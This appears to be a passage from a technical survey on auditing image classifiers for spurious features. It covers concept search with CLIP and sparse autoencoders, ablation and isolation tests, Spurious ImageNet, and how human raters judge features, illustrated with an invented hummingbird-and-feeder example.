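Oikarinen and Weng tested the labels on the output neurons of a ResNet-50, for which the correct label is the class name. When the labels were drawn from 20,000 common English words, their average similarity to the class names in a sentence-embedding model was 0.53, compared with about 0.3 for two other methods. Labels for hidden features are harder to check because training doesn't tie those features to names. Human evaluators judged the descriptions of 500 randomly chosen neurons to be a good match in 65.5% of cases on average.

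Dreyer and colleagues built a search tool on the same idea. For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the top-activating images, crops away the parts that hardly affect the neuron, and averages the CLIP embeddings of what remains. About 30 images were enough for the average to settle in their ImageNet experiments. With $\vartheta_k$ for the neuron's average and $T$ for the text encoder, the neuron's score for a text $t$ is

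$$s_k(t)=\cos\big(T(t),\vartheta_k\big)-\cos\big(T(\varnothing),\vartheta_k\big)$$

where $T(\varnothing)$ is the embedding of the prompt template with no concept filled in. The subtraction removes whatever similarity comes from the template alone. Dreyer and colleagues can then filter the hits by how much each one contributes to a prediction, which puts information about use back into a list sorted by resemblance.

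### Latents that share a space with words

For a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP's own embeddings, the search can skip the images, because the latents' decoder directions lie in the same space as CLIP's text embeddings. The method in *Discover-then-Name* (2024) therefore names a latent with direction $d_i$ by the closest word in a large vocabulary $V$:

$$\text{name}(i)=\arg\max_{v\in V}\,\cos\big(d_i,T(v)\big)$$

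To search for latents instead of labeling them, one fixes the word $v$ and sorts the latents by the same cosine. This doesn't work for an ordinary ImageNet classifier such as a ResNet-50. Its 2,048 activations have no matching text encoder, so a direction in that space can't be compared with a word until someone has collected the images that activate it most.

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this naming method to a "Matryoshka" SAE, which learns coarse and fine features together by reconstructing its input at several levels of sparsity. They kept a name only if its cosine exceeded 0.42 and it scored at least twice as high as the second-best word, and they allowed each latent only one word. This left 140 concepts in a dictionary of 6,144 latents. Depending on the type of SAE, dictionaries of the same size trained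 on the same data yielded between 8 and 238 valid concepts, and the sparser ones generally yielded more.

The other latents may still be meaningful. The vocabulary came from image captions and contained near-duplicates such as "blue", "blau" and "bleu". A good latent for blue could fail the second test because "bleu" scores almost as high as "blue". Zaigrajew and colleagues warn that the vocabulary prevents firm conclusions about how many concepts the SAE learned.

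A more direct approach is to train CLIP so that its features respond to words. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) modified ordinary CLIP training by expanding the embedding to 55,296 entries and setting negative values to zero, which left fewer than 1% of the entries active on a typical input. Most of the resulting features respond to both images and text. To name a feature, Qin and colleagues ran 98,619 words through the text encoder and chose the words that activated it most. To find features for a concept, they ran the concept word through the same encoder and took the most active features, without computing cosine similarity.

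ImageNet accuracy was 77.0% to 77.1%, close to the ordinary version's 78.0%. But the method requires training CLIP from scratch on 2.2 billion image-text pairs, and Qin and colleagues say that their findings about the sparse model don't transfer directly to existing CLIP models. A feature's name can also change during training. Feature 40397 responded first to "goatee", then to "Ryan Gosling" and finally to "David Beckham".

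A third option makes it possible to search a network by word even if it has no text encoder. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) trains a single set of 8,192 latents jointly on CLIP's image encoder, CLIP's text encoder and DINO, a vision model trained without captions. For each image and its caption, SPARC adds up each latent's scores from the three sources and activates only the latents with the highest totals, so the same latents are active for all three.

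When each source instead chose its own latents, almost half of the latents never responded to text, so no word could have retrieved them, however well they matched a picture. With the shared choice, 84.4% were active for all three sources and the rest for none. The shared choice largely forces this agreement, so the figure alone doesn't show that a latent means the same thing in each source. A separate comparison based on the objects in the images gives better evidence. The overlap was 0.80 (where 1 is perfect), compared with 0.22 for an earlier method.

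### Searching with pictures of the concept

A researcher can also collect pictures that contain the concept and look for the features that are unusually active on them. This avoids the question of whether CLIP's idea of a word matches the network's. Baker's method, ESSI (Efficient Semantic Sparse Identification), works this way. He developed it for SDXL-Turbo, a model that generates images from text, where the goal is to find SAE latents that can remove a concept from a picture or add it. The search has four steps:

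1. Generate 25 images of the concept from varied prompts and record the latents' activations at every patch of one layer.
2. Use a segmentation model to mark which patches belong to the object.
3. Rank the latents by how much more of the total activation they account for on this object than on other objects.
4. Find the smallest set of top-ranked latents that is enough to tell the object's patches from the rest of the same images.

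For latent $i$ and concept $c$, the ranking score is

$$\text{score}(i,c)=\frac{\mu_i(c)}{\sum_j\mu_j(c)}-\frac{\mu_i(\neg c)}{\sum_j\mu_j(\neg c)}$$

Here $\mu_i(c)$ is the average activation of latent $i$ inside the masks of the concept's images, and $\mu_i(\neg c)$ is its average inside the masks of all other concepts' images. Baker adds a tiny constant to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A latent that accounts for 12% of the activation on birds and 2% on other objects scores 0.10. Like the contrastive contribution score, this score subtracts what a feature does on everything else, but it doesn't use any weights to a class.

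The fourth step trains a linear probe on the chosen latents alone, aiming for 95% of the accuracy that a probe reaches with every latent in the dictionary. ESSI uses binary search to find the smallest set that meets this target, up to a limit of 64 latents. Binary search relies on accuracy never falling as latents are added, and Baker logs the sizes that the search tries so that this can be checked.

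Baker compared ESSI with several methods on 20 objects, including birds, towers and sandwiches. SAeUron, by Cywiński and Deja (2025), uses the same ranking score as ESSI but averages over the whole image instead of the masked object. It then tries many combinations of feature count and editing strength, generating images for each. CASL, by He and colleagues (2026), learns a map from the latents to an edit that moves a picture towards the concept's name in CLIP's space. It keeps the latent with the largest effect in that map.

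The removal score in the table below averages two shares: the share of pictures of the object that a classifier no longer recognises as that object, and the share of pictures of other objects that it still recognises correctly. An edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5. The insertion score divides the change in the concept's logit by the average change in the other 19 logits, so a score below 1 means that the edit changed the other logits more, on average, than the concept's own. "Automatic" means that a probe set the editing strength without generating images, and "searched" means that the strength was chosen by trying several on generated images.

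| Method | Removal, automatic | Removal, searched | Insertion, automatic | Insertion, searched | Operations to select features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESSI | 0.833 | 0.911 | 1.994 | 2.641 | 27.8 trillion |
| SAeUron | 0.850 | 0.960 | 2.592 | 2.476 | 250 quadrillion |
| CASL | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.536 | 0.510 | 56.3 quadrillion |

SAeUron was better at removal with either strength. ESSI had the highest insertion score, but only with the searched strength. CASL did about as well at removal as no edit. This may not have been a fair test of CASL, because Baker had to reimplement it for a different image generator and a wider range of concepts than its creators had used, and none of the settings he tried worked well. All the results come from a single random seed.

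ESSI's main advantage is that it selects features with far less computation, using about 9,000 times fewer operations than SAeUron and 2,000 times fewer than CASL. But its best scores depend on a searched strength, and that search adds 30.6 quadrillion operations per concept. SAeUron's total already includes such a search, so when both totals include it, ESSI uses only about eight times fewer operations. Two older selection methods that Baker ran on the same stored activations need practically the same amount of computation as ESSI, so the reduction comes mostly from not generating images during the search.

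Applying ESSI to an image classifier wouldn't require generating pictures, since labelled photographs of the class already exist. It would still require the masks and an SAE for the layer. Baker tested the selected latents on edited pictures, so his results don't show how well they would explain a class logit.

### How a search goes wrong

A search returns a top hit even when the network has no feature for the concept, because some feature always has the highest score. Zaigrajew and colleagues list this as a limitation of naming by cosine, which is why they use a threshold of 0.42. Such a threshold doesn't carry over to other set-ups. Their SAE subtracts a constant vector from its input, and when they subtracted the same vector from the text embeddings, even the best scores fell to between 0.15 and 0.2. The old threshold would have rejected every match, although more than 95% of the concepts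 kept the same top feature.

An auditor can more safely judge a hit by comparing it with a null. The null can be the top scores from searches for a few dozen things the network is unlikely to have learned. If the best feature for "hummingbird" scores no higher than those, the search has probably found nothing. The probe in ESSI doesn't solve this problem on its own. Its target is 95% of the accuracy of a probe with all the latents, which is easy to reach if that accuracy is poor. If no set reaches the target, ESSI still returns the maximum number of latents. An auditor should therefore report the accuracy of the full probe along with the chosen set.

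Wording can also change the order of the results, since a different phrase has a different embedding and every cosine changes with it. Some names are ambiguous. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one a bird and the other a machine, and the bare word doesn't specify which one the auditor means. A general word such as "mammal" may strongly match both a cat latent and a dog latent without being the right name for either. Longer descriptions don't always help. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues note that CLIP's heatmaps become scattered when it receives a full caption, so they used short phrases such as "a bus" for their comparison. Running several phrasings would show how much a ranking depends on the wording, and the auditor could keep the features that stay near the top.

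Background raises a unit's score for a class when it appears with that class more than with others. For example, the top-activating images of a unit that detects bird feeders will often show hummingbirds, so the average embedding of the whole photographs lies close to that of the word "hummingbird", and the unit looks like a hummingbird detector. Cropping the images, as Dreyer and colleagues do, or masking the object, as Baker does, reduces this error. In the example-based search, subtracting the score on other concepts also removes some of the background's effect, but only for background that all the concepts share. This roughly cancels out a jungle that appears behind every object, but not feeders that appear only behind hummingbirds.

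For an audit, though, removing the background can hide features the auditor needs to find. A feeder lies outside the hummingbird's mask, so ESSI would rank the feeder latent low or leave it out, even if the classifier relies on it heavily. It would be better to run the ranking both with and without masks. Latents that rank high only without masks are candidates for spurious features, and ablation can show whether the network uses them.

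The last common failure is to stop at the top hit when several latents carry the concept. Baker's results for "human" may be a case of this. ESSI's edit barely worked, with a removal score of 0.510 at either editing strength, while SAeUron reached 0.913 and 0.869. For "birds", ESSI used the same latents at both strengths and went from 0.510 with the automatic strength to 0.995 with the searched one, so the problem there was the strength rather than the selection. A small set of latents can be enough for a probe to detect people in a picture while other latents still carry enough information to draw them. Qin and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a model that describes pictures. The more of a label's top features they switched off, the further the description moved from that label, although they were also boosting a different label. A search should therefore report a set of features and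 how much each added feature changes the result.

### Editing the list of concepts

Labelling methods can only choose from the word list they are given. Oikarinen and Weng measured how much this matters by changing the list while keeping the network and the images fixed. The average similarity of the labels to the true class names was 0.42 with the concepts from Network Dissection's annotated images, 0.53 with 20,000 common words, and 0.97 with the ImageNet class names. A poor label may therefore only mean that the right word was missing from the list.

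La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, let users change the list and rerun the explanation. The user supplies concepts in groups, for example objects in one and colours in another. A segmentation model that accepts arbitrary words then assigns every pixel to the most likely concept in each group. Finally, a search looks for the logical combination of up to three concepts that best covers the places where the neuron is active, such as "(cat AND white) OR dog". The measure of fit is the intersection over union:

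$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap M|}{|A\cup M|}$$

where $A$ is the set of pixels where the neuron's activation falls in a chosen range and $M$ is the set of pixels that the combination covers. After reading the result, the user can add or remove concepts, and the program redraws the masks only for the groups that changed.

On 512 neurons of a scene classifier, the segmentation model's masks gave results close to those from masks drawn by people. The average IoU was 0.212 for the lowest range of activations, against 0.219 with human masks, and 0.079 for the highest range, against 0.070. Each figure measures the fit to that method's own masks, so the small lead in the highest range doesn't show that the segmentation model's masks are more accurate. In that range, with either kind of mask, the overlap between a neuron's activations and the best combination was on average less than a tenth of their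 combined area.

For the hummingbird classifier, a list without "bird feeder" would force the feeder's pixels into another category, perhaps "lamp" or "bottle", and a rater would see a strange explanation. Adding the missing term and rerunning would correct it without changing the network. With cosine-based naming, however, adding words can't lower a feature's best score, because the old words are still available. An auditor who keeps adding even arbitrary words will see the scores improve, and so has to repeat the null comparison with each new list.

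## Testing whether the top-ranked features drive the prediction

A feature can match a class closely and still have little effect on the network's prediction. Its weight to the class may be close to zero, like that of the invented red-flower unit. It may raise another class's logit as much as the target's. If it is in an earlier layer, later layers may not use it, or may get the same information from other features. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* describes a latent that reliably tracked a property of the recorded events. Setting it to zero increased the network's error in estimating a direction by only 0.034 degrees, while removing unrelated latents that fired about as often increased it by 0.024 degrees.

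Testing whether the top-ranked features drive the prediction makes sense before asking for human feedback, because raters usually see what activates a feature and not how the feature affects the output. A removal test switches the feature off and measures how the output changes. An isolation test uses inputs that contain only what the feature detects and checks whether the network still predicts the class.

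### Removing a feature

A removal test for "hummingbird" could go like this:

1. Take photographs of hummingbirds and of other classes that played no part in the ranking. For each, record the hummingbird logit, the strongest rival's logit and the predicted class.
2. Fix the feature at a constant value, usually zero or its average, and run the rest of the network.
3. Measure the change in the hummingbird logit, in its lead over the rival and in accuracy on the hummingbird photographs.
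4. Do the same with randomly chosen features that are active about as often and as strongly.
5. Remove the top two, five and ten features together, and compare each set with random sets of the same size.

The comparison with random features is necessary because removing almost any feature does some damage. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) used 20 random sets of latents for each comparison, matched on how often and how strongly the latents fired. To remove SAE latents, the researchers encoded the layer's activity, set the chosen latents to zero, decoded the result and added back the original reconstruction error. Without that last step, damage from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction would look like damage from removing the latents.

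Checking whether removing the features affects the target class more than the others is also useful. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) divides the drop in the intended output by the average change in all the other outputs. A ratio near 1 means that the removal changed the intended output about as much as it changed the others on average. For an ImageNet classifier, the ratio would compare the drop in the hummingbird logit with the average change in the other 999 logits.

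Setting a unit in the last hidden layer to zero lowers the logit by exactly the unit's weight times its activation, so measuring the drop adds no information. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) has this problem. It subtracts the largest concept contributions from a reconstructed CLIP score and uses the average drop as a measure of faithfulness, but each drop is just the sum of the contributions subtracted. Checking whether the predicted class changes is more informative.

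Researchers also run the test in reverse, keeping the top features and removing all the others. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls this sufficiency and the ordinary removal test comprehensiveness. If the top features explain the prediction, it should change little when only those features are kept and a lot when they are removed.

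Removal tests understate a feature's importance when other features detect the same thing. If three units all detect feeders, removing one may change very little, and someone who tests them one at a time could conclude that none matters. Step 5 therefore removes units in groups.

Out-of-distribution activations can make a feature look more important than it is. When a test fixes a feature at a chosen value, the network may never have produced that value together with the rest of the image's activations. The later layers then receive a combination that training didn't prepare them for, and this alone may cause some of the damage. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average did more damage than setting them to zero in networks trained on CIFAR-10, even though the average sounds more neutral. One possible reason is that these units often output exactly zero, whereas a unit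 that is usually off rarely outputs its average. A result is more convincing if it holds for both values.

### The dispute over class-selective units

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers disagreed about whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than other units. Morcos and colleagues tested this on a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They computed each unit's selectivity, set the unit to zero and measured how much the network's error over all classes increased. For the digits, selectivity was almost unrelated to the increase in error (a correlation of 0.095). For CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, but this came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

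Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that removing a unit can greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes even when average accuracy barely changes. One of their networks, an AlexNet (an early convolutional design), sorted photographs into 365 types of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered its overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23% on "youth hostel" and 15% on "bedroom". Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50%.

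The largest drop among 365 classes can be large by chance, especially with only 200 test images per class, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions from the same layer. Removing a unit lowered accuracy on its worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did. They then removed units one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most lowered accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered the class's accuracy by about 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%, while removing random sets made almost no difference.

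A unit's selectivity partly predicted which class would be worst affected. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict that class from the unit's selectivity for every class. It was right 38% of the time, far better than guessing among 365 classes.

In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos objected to the removal test itself. It measures what happens to a network that learned to work with the unit in place, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units at all. They controlled selectivity during training instead, by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

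$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \times \text{mean selectivity}$$

A negative $\alpha$ discourages selective units and a positive one encourages them. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks for each setting. In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, $\alpha = -1$ reduced mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy, to about 25% at $\alpha = 5$. On CIFAR-10, another network lost only about 2% of its accuracy when they reduced selectivity almost to zero. They also checked whether the selectivity had moved into combinations of units, but even the most selective combinations had become less selective.

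These results are compatible because a network can classify well without selective units, while an ordinary network may still have them and depend on them for particular classes. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggests that selectivity in single neurons "may be a red herring" for understanding how networks function. Even if that is true of networks in general, an auditor is explaining one trained network and shouldn't discard a feature just because its selectivity is low.

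### Input features and output features

More recent evidence comes mostly from SAEs in language models, where the output is the next word instead of a class. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which respond to certain words in the text, from output features, which make the model produce certain words. They first pass a feature's direction straight through the model's output weights to find the 20 words it would promote most. The input score is the fraction of the feature's most strongly activating words that are also on this list.

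For the output score, they strongly boost the latent while the model processes a neutral phrase, "In my experience,". They then take the highest-ranked word from the list and compute

$$P = \Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p, \qquad S_{out} = P_{\text{boosted}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

where $r$ is the word's rank among all possible next words, $p$ is its probability and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. A high score means that boosting the latent makes one of its words a likely next word.

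Arad and colleagues computed an input score and an output score for 100 latents from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Most latents had one score near zero. High input scores were common in the first half of the layers, and high output scores were common in the last third. One latent responded to the word "primary" (input score 0.82) but had an output score of 0.000005. When the researchers boosted it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". Another latent had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and boosting it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

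Choosing latents by output score made it easier to steer the models towards a concept. With a strict threshold, the average number of concept words per generated text rose from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4, while discarding the same number of latents at random gave no significant improvement. Arad and colleagues also report a nearly threefold improvement over the scores published for SAEs in AxBench, an earlier benchmark. Filtering explains only part of that gain, because their rerun without filtering already scored higher than AxBench had reported. The best filter raised the rerun's score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer (a factor of about 1.9) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in the other (about 1.2).

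In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show mathematically why activations alone can't establish what a feature does. Ordinary inputs reveal the output only for the combinations of activations that occur. Suppose a feeder feature and a red-flower feature always rise and fall together. The data can't show which of them raises the hummingbird logit, and switching off only one creates a combination that the data never contained. Any score computed only from observed activations and outputs has this limit.

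Someone with access to the network can get the missing information from its gradients. If an intervention changes the activations $H$ by $\Delta$, and $F$ is the output, Guo and colleagues estimate the average effect as

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{T}\,\nabla F(H)\big]$$

For setting a latent to zero, this is the gradient-times-activation score with its sign reversed. It is only an approximation for large changes, but across four pairs of language models and SAEs, it correctly predicted the sign of the actual effect in 91–97% of the ablations that changed the output. A linear probe fitted to the activations did so in only 17–35%. The probe may have done worse than chance partly because it used only the activity at the last position in the text, so it predicted no change for latents that never fired there.

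In one example, Gemma 2 had to complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several steering methods and tasks and also found that the latents with the highest statistical scores weren't the best ones for steering.

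There is less evidence for image classifiers. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, boosted all the active SAE latents for each image in CLIP, which raised accuracy by up to 4.12 points. When they chose what to boost using similar images and their correct labels, the gain reached 21.44 points. They conclude that the latents that matter for reconstructing an image need not be the ones that help classify it. But most of the larger gain seems to come from the labels, since a comparison method that used them to steer CLIP gained 20.16 points in the same test.

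### Isolating what a feature detects

Removal tests work on the network's internals, while isolation tests change what the network sees. For the feeder feature, an isolation test has five steps:

1. Sort a large collection of photographs by how strongly they activate the feature.
2. Starting from the top, keep the photographs that show a feeder and no hummingbird.
3. Run them through the network and count how many it labels "hummingbird".
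4. Run similar photographs without a feeder, such as other garden scenes, for comparison.
5. Switch the feature off and run the feeder photographs again.

Neuhaus and colleagues used a version of the first three steps. For each feature, they examined the 625 highest-ranked photographs that their robust network assigned to the class. They kept those that showed no class object and that three other networks also assigned to the class. This left between 77 photographs for "hummingbird" and 179 for "freight car", where the spurious feature is graffiti. These photographs show that several networks make the mistake, but not how often, because the researchers kept only photographs that produced it.

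An isolation test can reveal a feature's effect even when several units detect it, since a feeder in the picture activates every unit that detects feeders. For the same reason, the test can't show which of those units drives the prediction. Step 5 addresses this by combining isolation with removal.

Real photographs also avoid most problems with unusual activations, because their contents occur together naturally. Edited photographs are more prone to these problems. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* adds noise to the core or spurious regions of an image and measures the drop in accuracy, but a network may fail partly because it has rarely seen such noise. Neuhaus and colleagues add that a mask cut closely around an object still reveals its shape, while a larger box can hide much of the scene. To control for the damage caused by editing, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations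 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) blurs randomly chosen regions as well as the region where the feature is active.

Cropping an image to the region where a feature is active can remove the cause of the activation. In a vision transformer, information moves between patches, so a feature may be active on one patch because of something in another. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) tested this by starting with a blank image and adding patches from the original. Patches chosen for their measured influence on the feature restored its activation much better than the patches where it had been most active.

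Even after a negative result, a feature may affect the prediction. If the network doesn't answer "hummingbird" for a feeder alone, the feeder may still raise the hummingbird logit and determine the prediction when the picture also contains a blurry bird.

### Why one test is not enough

The invented units from the earlier table show how the tests can disagree. Suppose one photograph shows a bee on a feeder with no bird, and another shows a hummingbird at a feeder. Assume that the biases are zero and that the feeder unit has no weight to "bee". The contributions to the "hummingbird" logit are then:

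| | Feeder without a bird | Same photograph, feeder unit off | Hummingbird at a feeder | Same photograph, feeder unit off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plumage | 0 | 0 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Feeder | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 0 |
| Red flowers | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Leaves | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "Hummingbird" logit | 3.77 | 0.77 | 5.60 | 2.60 |
| "Bee" logit | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
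| Predicted class | hummingbird | bee | hummingbird | hummingbird |

Even with no bird in the picture, the network gives "hummingbird" a higher logit than "bee", 3.77 to 3.00. Switching off the feeder unit lowers the hummingbird logit to 0.77, below that of "bee", which traces the mistake to this unit.

On the photograph with a hummingbird, removing the feeder unit doesn't change the answer, but the logit falls by more than half. An auditor who measured only accuracy on ordinary hummingbird photographs would have missed this drop and concluded that the feeder doesn't matter.

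Suppose the network has a second feeder unit that also contributes 3.00. The "hummingbird" logit for the photograph without a bird is then 6.77. Turning off either unit alone leaves 3.77, which is still higher than the "bee" logit, so the prediction changes only when both units are off.

### Spurious ImageNet

Neuhaus and colleagues turned the isolation test into a dataset, Spurious ImageNet. They chose 100 spurious features, each from a different class, and collected 75 real photographs for each. They included a photograph only if two people agreed that it showed the spurious feature and not the class object, and at least two of four networks still predicted the class.

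The dataset's score measures how well a network separates these photographs from real examples of the class. For "hummingbird", it compares the network's hummingbird probability on the 75 photographs without a hummingbird with its hummingbird probability on the ImageNet test photographs of hummingbirds. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), which has a simple meaning:

$$\text{AUC}_k = \Pr\big[\,p_k(x_{\text{class}}) > p_k(x_{\text{spurious}})\,\big]$$

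Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and the two images are random picks from the two groups (a tie counts as half). For example, if three hummingbird photographs get probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two feeder photographs get 0.7 and 0.3, the hummingbird has the higher probability in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means that the network does no better than chance. Neuhaus and colleagues average the score over all 100 classes:

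| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | larger ImageNet first, then 1,000 classes | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | larger ImageNet first, then 1,000 classes | 86.0% | 0.917 |
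| EVA-G CLIP | other large image collections first | 89.8% | 0.919 |

Accuracy is a poor predictor of the score. Among the networks trained only on the standard 1,000 classes, the ViT-B is less accurate than the ConvNeXt-L but separates the photographs better. Training first on a larger version of ImageNet, with about 21,000 classes, improved both networks' scores. That version has separate classes for some of the spurious features, including bird feeders, so training on it pushes a network to distinguish feeders from hummingbirds. Some classes, such as "flagpole" and "bookshop", were still strongly affected by spurious features.

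A network with a high AUC can still misclassify images, because AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities. If a network gives every feeder photograph a hummingbird probability of 0.6 and every real hummingbird 0.9, its AUC is 1, but it still labels every feeder "hummingbird". The robust ResNet-50's low AUC may also partly reflect how the researchers chose the photographs, since they used that network to find the 100 features and used its predictions to help select the images. Measuring how often a network mistakes feeders for hummingbirds would require feeder photographs chosen without using any network's predictions.

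## Showing features to people and recording their judgements

Ablation and isolation tests show whether a feature affects the prediction, but not what to call it or whether a good classifier should use it, so researchers ask raters those questions. Raters see only a few pictures and a question, not the feature itself, so the choice of pictures and the wording of the question largely determine what the researchers learn.

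### What each question can find out

Researchers mostly ask one of two questions. "Is this part of the object?" gets raters to say what the network should use. "What does this feature respond to?" gets them to say what the feature detects. Neither answer shows whether the network relies on the feature. Three of the invented hummingbird units show how the answers come apart:

| Feature | Is it part of a hummingbird? | What does it respond to? | Does the network rely on it? |
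| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plumage | Yes | Feathers | Yes (adds 1.60 to the logit on average) |
| Feeder | No | Bird feeders | Yes (adds 1.35) |
| Red flowers | No | Red flowers | Hardly (adds 0.10) |

Raters can fill in the first two columns of answers, but the third has to come from the weights and the tests. The feeder and the red flowers get the same answer to the first question, so an auditor who had only that answer would treat them as equally serious faults. Raters name each feature when they answer the second question, but the names don't identify either feature as a fault.

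Small changes in wording also matter. Singla and Feizi first told their workers that an attribute was spurious if someone could remove it without changing the object's label. Workers then marked limbs as spurious for "dog", because a dog is still recognisable when its legs are hidden. Singla and Feizi then asked instead whether the attribute is part of the object's definition, which made limbs a core feature. The feeder is spurious under either wording, but the first wording would also make a hummingbird's feet spurious.

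The second wording also produced odd results, with workers judging all five features spurious for the classes "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt". Each of these objects takes up a small part of most photographs that contain it. A feature that responded to the neighbouring keys would count as spurious for "space bar", although people rarely photograph a space bar without the rest of the keyboard.

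### What to put on the screen

Most displays start with top-activating examples, and researchers have to decide which images to search. Singla and Feizi showed the five training images that activated the feature most strongly among those the network predicted as the class. This keeps the display relevant to the class, but it can hide what the feature detects. If every picture shows a hummingbird at a feeder, the rater can't tell whether the feature responds to the bird or the feeder. A few strong examples from other classes would help, because a feature that detects feeders should also respond to a feeder with a sparrow on it.

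Heatmaps are meant to resolve this ambiguity. Singla and Feizi took the feature's grid of activations just before the network averages it into a single number. They scaled the grid from 0 to 1, enlarged it to the size of the photograph and coloured the high values red. Because of the scaling, even a photograph that barely activates the feature has a bright red spot somewhere. Printing the feature's average activation next to each picture would let raters see when this happens.

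A heatmap also shows only where the feature responds. De Santis and Bianchi, in *A Human-in-the-Loop Approach for Post-hoc Explainability of CNN-based Image Classification*, give the example of a heatmap centred on a cat's nose. The network may have learned to recognise the nose, the whiskers or the texture of the surrounding fur. Some features have no region to highlight. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss signals such as a person's gender or race, which heatmaps and altered images can't easily show.

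A feature visualisation can help when the heatmap covers several things, as it did with the cougar and the wires. Singla and Feizi showed altered versions of all five photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues preferred to start from a grey image because a photograph that already contains the feature tends to produce a visualisation much like the original.

The crowd workers seem to have made little use of the altered photographs. In the reasons they typed for their answers, they used "highlighted", the task's word for the heatmaps, more than 1,200 times and "amplified", its word for the altered photographs, only 29 times. But the instructions told them to ignore the altered photographs unless the red region covered more than one object, so they may mainly have been following instructions.

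For text classifiers, the display can be a word cloud of the phrases that activate a feature, as in *FIND*.

Researchers also have to decide whether to reveal the class name. Raters need the name to judge whether something is part of a hummingbird, but they don't need it to describe what a feature responds to, and it may suggest an answer. It is therefore safer to hide the name until they have described the feature.

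### Two ways to screen ImageNet

Singla and Feizi used a crowd, while Neuhaus and colleagues relied mainly on one expert:

| | Singla and Feizi | Neuhaus and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classes | 232 | 1,000 |
| Features per class | 5 neurons | 10 PCA components |
| Raters | 5 crowd workers per feature | 1 machine-learning researcher |
| Possible answers | part of the main object, a separate object, background | spurious, not spurious |
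| Second check | 5 workers compared more images for each spurious feature | another person reviewed every component marked spurious |
| Judged spurious | 160 of 1,160 | 322 of 10,000 |

Singla and Feizi chose their 232 classes by combining those that two networks classified best and worst. Each worker saw a left panel with the feature's five photographs, their heatmaps and altered versions. The right panel described the class with its name, a broader category, a dictionary definition, Wikipedia links and three more photographs. The worker then said what the red region highlighted, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and typed a reason. Singla and Feizi admitted only workers with at least 1,000 completed tasks and a 95% approval rate, and rejected short or generic reasons.

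A feature counted as spurious if most of the five workers who judged it chose "separate object" or "background". Of the 232 classes, 93 had at least one spurious feature. The features ranked fourth and fifth were spurious more often than the higher-ranked ones, so a longer list would probably have included more spurious features.

The questionnaire gave workers examples of correct answers, such as that a tree branch is not part of a bird and that graffiti is not part of a freight car. These examples help workers apply the definition consistently, but they also account for part of the agreement when workers later judge a branch to be spurious for some bird. Neuhaus and colleagues report that the crowd studies had found no spurious feature for freight cars, despite the graffiti example. That example could help only if the ranking selected a graffiti feature to show the workers.

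Singla and Feizi then tested whether a label based on five photographs would hold for more photographs. For each of the 160 spurious features, they took the 65 photographs that activated it most from those labelled as the class. These were about 5% of the class's training images. They collected five new answers per feature from workers, who compared the top five of the 65 with the bottom five. Workers could say that the heatmaps focused on the same attribute or on different ones, or that one of the two sets was unclear. For 152 features (95%), the majority answered "same".

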